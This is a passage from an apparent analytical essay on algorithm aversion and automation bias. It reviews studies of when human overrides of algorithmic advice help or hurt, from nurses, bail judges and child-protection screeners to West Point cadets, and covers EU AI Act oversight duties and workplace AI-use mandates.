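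According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. MIT Sloan adds sales forecasts for a product to the tasks where people prefer AI. Nurses and caseworkers mostly deal with individuals, so their work is largely the kind for which people prefer a human. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the framework concerns how capable people believe AI to be, so someone who prefers a good doctor to a bad diagnostic system would count as averse. Many of the examples also concern patients and job applicants, whose preferences may differ from those of the staff using the system.

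Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people, mostly about consumers, and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21. The aversion shrank towards zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of competence, and was smaller in more realistic studies. Part of the decline may reflect better AI. People who rated AI poorly when it performed badly, and rate it higher now, were never averse in the strict sense.

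The evidence conflicts on who is averse to algorithms. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite a review that found better-educated people more accepting of algorithms, and older people and women less so. But Logg and colleagues found no effect of age, and *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The findings of two meta-analyses also conflict on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people respond worst to them, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

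Few of these results are good evidence about people who use current AI every day. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, a study of 400 employed South Koreans with workplace pensions. In spring 2024, participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw a recommendation from one of two OpenAI models of the time, and could then revise their choice. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested change. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was superior revised just as much, but less of their revision was in the AI's direction. Only a minority rejected the advice outright. But everyone received AI advice, so, as Choi and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't test whether people would have followed a human more closely. Participants also didn't see the AI make a series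 of mistakes, which is what turned people away in 2015.

### When scepticism improves accuracy

People who distrust AI can be better at catching its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions but presented them as an AI's. Participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic traits. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

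The sceptics had formed their view before they saw any suggestions, so they had no evidence about this particular system. Their scepticism probably helped because it made them check, and they had the table they needed in front of them. Participants let more errors through when the researchers required them to correct the errors they flagged, which took more effort. Dietvorst's participants could not check a prediction before betting on it. They could only accept or refuse the model, and distrusting it cost them money. A sceptical nurse who responds to a high score by examining the patient is therefore in a much better position than one who closes the screen.

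### The West Point experiment

Soldiers may have to decide within seconds whether to follow an AI system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025 for a small amount of course credit. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

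Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, with some features obscured. The last five were harder. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether its recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation.

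In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias. They count rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion, which occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. On these figures, the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but about as averse to the AI's advice.

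The difference in automation bias is fairly solid. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the trials with wrong AI advice separately, adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to it, age and sex. The estimated chance of following the advice was then 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suggest that military education and training in AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar, and were much better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely above chance for a question with two answers.

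The aversion figures are much weaker evidence because the experiment recorded only whether a participant switched her answer. As Kahn and colleagues admit, she may keep her first answer because she is confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

The counts also seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes them as covering cases in which the AI contradicted it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44% of them with an AI adviser, which makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the results. For the public, the corresponding figures are about 1,580 and 1,592. Because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, it should have agreed with the first answer about half the time, so excluding agreements should have removed about half the trials. If agreements were included, a cadet who was right,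 saw the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

Random advice also meant that the supposedly well-tested AI was right only about half the time. Participants couldn't have known this, but a cadet who could identify three in four aircraft unaided had little to gain from its advice, and refusing it isn't aversion in the strict sense.

The comparison between AI and human advisers avoids most of these difficulties. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. (The paper's descriptive tables give overall switching rates about twice as high.) Neither group showed any sign of resisting an adviser because it was a machine. The description of the adviser's testing did affect the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers called it extensively tested and in 4.6% when they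 said it was still undergoing testing. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried that it was dangerous and less convinced that it was more accurate than humans.

### What an experiment must show

To count a refusal as aversion, an experiment must show that the algorithm outperforms the alternative over many similar cases and that participants had evidence of this. It needs a human adviser for comparison, because people discount advice of every kind and might ignore a person just as readily. It must also separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own answers. Researchers can do this by making the alternative someone else's judgement, or by asking participants how sure they are before they see the advice.

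| Experiment | Was the algorithm better than the alternative? | Did participants have evidence of this? | Was there a human adviser for comparison? | Did it rule out self-confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, model or stranger | Yes | Yes, in the group that saw both perform | Yes, a less accurate one | Yes |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, model or oneself | Yes | Yes, in the groups that saw both perform | No | No |
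| Logg and colleagues, identical advice | Equal to the human advice by design | No | Yes | Largely, by comparing advisers |
| Kahn and colleagues | No, it was right about half the time | No, only a description of its testing | Yes | Only in the comparison of advisers |
| Choi and colleagues | No single right answer | No | No | No |

Dietvorst's experiment with strangers comes closest to demonstrating aversion. It used a simple statistical model, and its participants, whose average age was in the early twenties, could earn up to $10 for accurate predictions.

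### From the laboratory to the workplace

Research on military personnel has so far focused more on attitudes than on decisions. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment, in which serving US officers judged hypothetical systems with randomly varied features so that the researcher could estimate how much each feature mattered. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work and an earlier study of cadets show that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. An officer can insist on oversight and still use the system, so wanting oversight isn't aversion. Because trust and reliance often diverge, opinions about imaginary systems are a poor guide to what officers would do with a real one under orders.

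Experienced professionals may resist advice more than laboratory volunteers do. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same tasks, including forecasts about cyberattack sanctions and Brexit. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and with algorithmic advice available, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The experiment shows experts ignoring advice in general, although Protte and Mir Djawadi cite it among the evidence that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. If a senior doctor ignores an AI system for the same reason, she would probably ignore a junior colleague too, and a more accurate system might not change her mind.

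Workers may also have something to lose if the system succeeds. Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people in countries with low unemployment were more favourable to AI. Jackson Lu, one of its researchers, told MIT that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. Someone who rejects good advice to protect her job may have no doubts about its quality, and her refusal can make sense for her even when it harms the patient. Experiments in which nobody's job is at risk can't measure how common such refusals are.

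Liability has a similar effect. If managers blame a nurse for every unnecessary call, a false alarm is worse for her than for the hospital, and she will ignore alarms that the hospital would want her to answer. If they blame her for every override, she may follow advice that she believes is wrong. In both cases, her behaviour is weak evidence of what she thinks of the score. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which might encourage staff to leave an alert unanswered when they are unsure.

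*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, but they may also have had better data or better forecasters, so the evidence is hard to interpret.

Laboratory experiments may overstate aversion in two ways. Participants usually spend less than an hour with the algorithm, but Beck and colleagues cite evidence that distrust can fade with experience, which is one argument for compulsory trial periods. Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject the model entirely, while Choi and colleagues cite findings that resistance declines when users keep some control over the final decision.

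Protte and Mir Djawadi report from several other studies that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. This is the finding most likely to carry over to the workplace, where the effect may be even stronger. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice prediction, including those the model got right. A nurse mostly notices the false alarms, so she may conclude that a good system is useless. She would be wrong, but her distrust would count as algorithm aversion only if the hospital had given her a full record of the system's results or she could easily have obtained one.

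## When overriding the system helps and when it hurts

A manager who knows about algorithm aversion may forbid staff to override an accurate system, or require them to get a supervisor's approval first. The manager reasons that overrides lower accuracy because the system is more accurate than its users on average.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the averages include all the cases in which the user and the system agree, and users override the system only when they disagree with it. Whether overrides help or hurt depends on who is right in those cases. Similarly, the Copenhagen alerts mattered only in calls where they would have changed the dispatcher's response.

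### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the deterioration score and a nurse each classify 1,000 patients as needing a doctor or not. The score is correct for 900 of them, the nurse for 850, and both for 800.

| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Score wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

They disagree about 150 patients. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time they disagree. If the nurse always defers to the score, the ward gets 900 decisions right, and if she always follows her own view, it gets 850. Now suppose she overrides the score for 60 of the 150 and is right about 40. She corrects 40 errors and adds 20, so the ward gets 920 right, more than either could alone. If she is right about only 20 of the 60, the total falls to 880. In general:

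correct decisions = system's correct decisions + right overrides − wrong overrides

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. That is hard for the nurse to achieve, because she is right in only 50 of the 150 disagreements. If she picked 60 of them at random, she would be right about 20 times, which gives the bad result of 880. To reach 920, she has to know which of her disagreements with the score to act on.

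The two averages don't determine how much the nurse could add. With the same totals of 900 and 850 correct, she and the system might both be right about as few as 750 patients. She would then be right every time the system was wrong, and perfectly chosen overrides would bring the total to 1,000, compared with 950 in the table.

The one-half threshold also applies only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose a missed patient is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call. By the rule for heeding alarms, the nurse can then add a call when she has more than a 10% chance of being right, but should cancel one only when she is more than 90% sure it is unnecessary. A hospital could sensibly let nurses add calls freely but ask them for a reason when they cancel one.

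### Hiring managers and bail judges

Several field studies have found that users fall short of the standard. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned the answers to an online questionnaire into a green, yellow or red rating. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over a better-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

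Turnover was expensive for these firms, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the hires stayed about 6% less time, after adjustment for location, the local labour market and the mix of applicants. In the firms that recorded hourly output, there was no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

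The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. They therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over for someone with a worse rating and then hired in a later month. Among those passed over for reds, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison comes close to isolating the cases where managers disagreed with the ratings, but it leaves out applicants who were never hired.

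Bail decisions are harder to score because nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail before trial would have missed court or committed a crime if released. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) accounts for differences in leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. It also uses the records of lenient judges to estimate how the defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved, which is possible because the large mid-Atlantic city it studies assigns cases to judges nearly at random.

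In *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024), Angelova and colleagues report that these judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They estimate that the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

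The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the other judges and used the information in the algorithm's reports similarly, but they made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less willing to release other defendants, including low-risk ones.

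*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. That is too few to show what makes a judge good at overriding the system, but a general ban on overrides still seems wasteful if a court can use past results to identify the judges who override well.

### What the user knows and the system doesn't

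Sometimes an organisation can tell where overrides will help without assessing anyone individually. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha describe such a case, at a US car parts retailer, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer used a data-driven tool to choose which slow-selling products to remove from its shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer then carried out the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, for 12 months and across more than 30,000 products.

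Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. Most products were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well with new parts because the tool had no sales history to work from, while the buyers could ask their suppliers. These manufacturers also sell to the dealers who repair cars under warranty, so they know early which parts are wearing out. The retailer would probably have done better by allowing overrides only for new products than by allowing all overrides or none.

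A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), let merchants intervene at a different point. They could change the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm before it made its calculation. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Kesavan and colleagues studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products, only 521 of them in the growth stage, so new products probably don't account for the whole gain. Perhaps merchants do better when they supply a missing fact and leave the calculation to the algorithm. But the two experiments concerned different decisions, and neither compared the two kinds of intervention directly.

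College advisers also seem to use knowledge that a computer lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students at risk of dropping out. It compared students who looked alike in the university's data and tested whether the advisers' actions were related to how the students later fared. By this test, about two in three interventions could have drawn on something the algorithm didn't know, and the advisers recorded money troubles and personal circumstances in their notes. The test can't prove that the advisers chose well, since an action may be related to later results without improving them. Most of these interventions weren't overrides, because the algorithm only flagged students and left the response to the adviser.

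### Child-protection hotlines

Staff at child-protection hotlines decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and their overrides are among the most closely studied. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its call screeners a statistical tool that uses public records to rate each report's risk from 1 to 20. It marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, but screeners could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

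A technical fault then caused the tool to display some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how screeners had handled the cases with wrong ones. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes support their choices. Among the cases they investigated in that range, the county provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the rest.

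Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated cases scored too high about as often as cases scored correctly.

The study doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. A family whose true score is high usually has a worrying history, and screeners could read the records and hear the caller, so a screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of those families. But screeners as a group did take notice of the tool, since the share of the riskiest cases they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners were helped by still having the original records and by having learned the job before the tool arrived. People trained after its introduction may not be as good at catching its errors.

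In April 2022, another group of researchers repeated their analysis of how the same tool affected Black and white families, after the county sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in cases where staff had a choice, the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

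Part of that difference arises because the tool alone would have investigated more children of both races. But the ratio also narrows. The tool alone would have investigated Black children at 1.36 times the rate of white children, compared with 1.16 times when staff made the decisions. The gap was 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so staff prevented a larger disparity but did not remove much of the existing one.

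It is unclear whether staff overrides made decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right in 51.0% of cases and staff using the tool in 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool alone was right in 48.4% and staff using it in 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate. They also object to judging staff by how well they predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, because staff have other things to consider.

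A randomised trial covering 4,681 children gives firmer evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in a US county where teams of about five people meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. The score used only past records, so only the team could weigh the new allegation.

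Children in families for whom the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. Yet the teams didn't carry out more investigations, either overall or of children with high scores. They seem to have used the score to think harder about the rest of the case. They wrote more in their notes about who had custody and what had recently changed in the family, and almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

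Grimon and Mills also followed children who had the highest score, 20, but whom the team decided not to investigate. When teams couldn't see the score, these children later came to more harm than average, by nearly 0.6 standard deviations on an index built from hospital records. When teams could see the score and still decided not to investigate, the difference from average was only about 0.1. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .07). If it is real, an order to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added little, because teams that saw the score were already finding most of the children the order was meant to protect.

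The law ruled out a trial of the algorithm acting alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the score still did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

### Overrides as a limited resource

A caseworker who can tell when the system is wrong may still let some of its errors stand because her overrides are limited. Each one may require a supervisor's agreement or a free place in a scarce kind of housing. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a budget that must last for a fixed period. With one override left and two days to go, she should use it today only if the gain is larger than what she can expect from saving it. If tomorrow's case has an even chance of offering a gain, and such gains average 10 units, the expected gain from saving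 the override is 5 units, so she should accept the system's mistake today if correcting it would gain less than that.

How long a user should save her overrides depends on how much the possible gains vary. If most overrides would help a little but a few would avert a disaster, she should save them. If they would all help by similar amounts, she may as well use them early.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignment more often when housing places had recently opened up, on Mondays, and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. The researchers inferred the usual assignment rule from past decisions and didn't test whether the departures helped anyone. Still, when the override rate falls, managers may mistake a shortage of housing places for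 growing trust in the system.

### Distrust as a safeguard

People who defend the right to override often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983. A satellite system, built long before modern AI, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

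Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar hadn't picked anything up. He later said he had been far from certain, but he didn't need to be. Passing on a false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war, whereas if the missiles had been real, radar would have detected them some minutes later.

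His story became famous because he was right and the stakes were enormous. In a less famous case, dismissing the warning was a mistake. On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates working with a new radar set in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the officer who took their call, told them not to worry about it. He too had a plausible reason, because he was expecting American bombers from California. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Famous cases can't show how often people are right to dismiss a warning, because that requires a count of all the warnings they dismissed, including the forgotten ones.

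Distrusting a system does not protect against its failures once alert fatigue has set in. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, an engineer who founded the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25 radiation machine, which ran on conventional software. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators learned to press a key and carry on, sometimes dozens of times a day. Some of the faults were real, and six patients received massive overdoses. Three of them died.

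In the British Post Office scandal, users had well-founded doubts but no power to act on them. From 1999 the Post Office required the people who ran its branches, most of them self-employed subpostmasters, to use Horizon, an accounting system that was also conventional software. When Horizon showed money missing, the subpostmaster had to make up the shortfall. Many insisted the system was wrong, and helpline staff told some of them that nobody else had the problem. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned the convictions.

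The Post Office's mistake resembles the argument for banning overrides. Horizon could be right about the great majority of accounts and still be wrong in many of the disputes. Suppose that out of 10,000 monthly accounts, 20 show a shortfall because somebody stole money and 10 because of a bug. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but a third of the shortfalls are false, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a disputed shortfall is real.

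During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had the authority to stop an attack but too little reason, time or information to do so. In March, the software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on a Patriot battery's radar, and the battery shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

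The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. It also noted that real targets were rare, which made false ones likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

More distrust of the system might not have been enough to save the Tornado. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked its full communications equipment, so it had limited information about what else was in the air. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. Human judgement is not always cautious, either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner while the ship's own system correctly showed it climbing.

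An organisation that relies on its staff to catch a system's errors has to give them something to check the system against and the freedom to act on what they find. Petrov and the Allegheny screeners had both. The subpostmasters were not free to act, and the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had no way to check.

### The legal power to disregard a system

European law will require some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes software for prioritising emergency calls and many AI medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, decide in any particular situation not to use them, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.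 The Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military purposes.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 report, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A hospital's deterioration score would probably fall under the later date.

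Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting those workers to a high-risk system at work. This clearly covers software that allocates shifts or rates performance, but it is less clear that it covers a nurse who uses a score about her patients. Employers only have to inform workers, although national law may go further. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

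The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives employers a reason to want real overrides, because it restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. An employer whose caseworkers approve every score may therefore struggle to argue that a human made the decision.

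In the United States, professional rules and union contracts are the main protection for nurses. California's standards for registered nurses require them to act as the patient's advocate, which includes trying to change decisions that go against the patient's interests. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it makes no exception for decisions that software recommended. Some nurses' unions have also negotiated contracts that allow new technology to support a nurse's clinical judgement but not replace it. Such a clause gives a nurse grounds for a grievance if a manager disciplines her for overriding a score.

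BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which managers assessed workers who could follow an AI system's advice or use their own judgement. The managers penalised workers for overriding the AI, even when the override was the better decision.

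## What ordering people to use AI achieves

Managers who punish overrides are trying to control what staff do with an AI system's advice, whereas a mandate is aimed at the many staff who never ask for it. Employers usually judge a mandate by recorded use, such as boxes ticked on the ward, log-ins, or questions typed into a chatbot. Recorded use can rise without any change in real use, meaning how often people take the system's output into account in their work. Even when real use rises, results such as the number of patients who collapse unnoticed may not change.

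The nurse who enters twenty ticks at the end of her shift increases only recorded use. If the hospital made her discuss each score with a colleague, she would actually use the scores, but her patients would benefit only if the scores added to what the two nurses already knew. Managers can count ticks the same day but may need a year to learn whether fewer patients are collapsing, so a mandate can look successful long before anyone knows what it has achieved.

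### The case for compulsory use

People who favour mandates argue that staff hold mistaken beliefs about new tools and that voluntary use won't correct them. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, the management researcher Jiankun Sun says that staff who distrust a tool try it only on unimportant work, which makes it look worse than it is and deepens their distrust.

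Suppose a saleswoman has 100 leads (potential customers), half of them promising. Promising leads buy 30% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether she or the company's algorithm handles them. She distrusts the algorithm, so she gives it only 20 leads, 16 of them weak. On average it makes 2.8 sales, a rate of 14%. Her own 80 leads include 46 promising ones and produce an average of 17.2 sales, or 21.5%. The algorithm would have done just as well with her leads, but its lower rate seems to confirm her distrust.

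Sun and three colleagues found this kind of selective use at a Chinese online education company. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied sales staff who booked trial classes for prospective students. The staff could pick a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose one. They used the algorithm for about a fifth of their leads, often the unpromising ones. The algorithm dates from 2019 and is much simpler than current AI.

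The company divided 171 sales staff into three groups from 30 May to 19 June 2019. It required 59 of them to use the algorithm, barred 53 from using it and left 59 free to choose. To enforce the order, it replaced the list of teachers on the required group's booking screen with a button that let the algorithm choose, so staff in that group could not fake their use of it.

Over the month after the trial, the required group's use of the algorithm rose by 15.8 percentage points, from about 21% of bookings to about 37%, compared with the group that had been free to choose. Staff used it for good leads more than they had before, and the effect didn't fade over time, according to Imperial College London. But once staff had a choice again, they still made most bookings by hand.

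Any effect on sales was too small to detect. Cao and colleagues report in the paper's appendices that the group required to use the algorithm converted 0.28 percentage points more of its leads into purchases during the trial, after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.3 points. The group's performance did not change significantly after the trial either, and the researchers calculate that they would probably have detected an effect of 5%. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, the algorithm saved staff a good deal of manual effort. The order therefore increased real use and made the work easier, but there is no sign that it led the company to sell more.

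Xinyu Cao, who led the study, told CUHK Business School that the original aim was only to evaluate the tool fairly. The company couldn't have done that through voluntary use, because staff were giving the algorithm the worst leads. A fair evaluation is a good reason for a short mandate, even if nobody changes their habits afterwards.

### What the sales staff learned

Cao and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to learning rather than habit. In the group required to use the algorithm, people whose conversion rate rose most during the trial also increased their use of it most afterwards. The group that was free to choose showed no such pattern. Cao argues that habit would have led everyone in the required group to carry on in much the same way.

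Individual staff may have drawn the wrong lessons, though. Compared with the period before the trial, conversion rates rose by an average of 1.64 percentage points in the required group and 1.56 points in the group that was free to choose. The changes also varied about as much from person to person in both groups. The people who did best with the algorithm had probably mostly been lucky with their leads, but they credited the algorithm. Their new opinion was still more accurate on average, because they had underrated a tool that performed as well as they did. But three weeks of good or bad luck could also lead staff to favor a poor tool or dismiss a sound one.

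The appendices also complicate the idea of a vicious cycle. Before the trial, how much staff used the algorithm didn't depend on how its earlier bookings had turned out. This supports the claim that voluntary use taught them little, but it is also evidence against the second half of the cycle, in which poor results put staff off using the algorithm.

Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, lost confidence in a model after seeing its results, but they had expected far too much of it at first. The sales staff seem to have expected too little, and when a teacher the algorithm had chosen didn't buy, that didn't obviously mean it had chosen wrongly.

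The order doesn't seem to have caused anyone to leave the company. Thirty of the 171 staff left during the three weeks, but at similar rates in all three groups.

### Usage quotas

Most of the mandates companies introduced in 2025 and 2026 were quite different from this trial. Many had no end date and applied to general-purpose assistants that staff could use for almost anything. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a November 2026 Washington Post report that some employers required staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a certain number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage.

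Other employers tied AI use to promotions or performance reviews. According to the newsletter AI Central, one company told senior managers in an internal email that their use of its main AI tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" when it decided on promotions. At Block, the payments company, Jack Dorsey ordered all employees to use generative AI every day and made this part of their performance reviews, while the company was cutting about 10% of its staff.

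State of AI, a reference website, reports that the software company IgniteTech introduced "AI Mondays", when employees could work only on AI projects, and replaced about 80% of its staff between early 2023 and early 2024. Its reported profit margin was about 75%, compared with the usual 25% to 35% in the industry. But because the company replaced most of its staff, its results can't show whether the order changed anyone's mind, and cutting staff can raise margins by itself.

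Quotas also gave staff a reason to waste money. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a report that Amazon employees were "tokenmaxxing", or running up usage to meet the company's AI targets. Meta had set up a leaderboard of AI users, and Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. By the end of July, employers were changing their incentives as the costs became clear, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

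Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford University, told the Washington Post that employees can use a lot of tokens without creating much value. A report he co-authored found that mandates may increase productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and lose interest, and then find ways to meet the requirement mindlessly.

### A company that fined staff for too few queries

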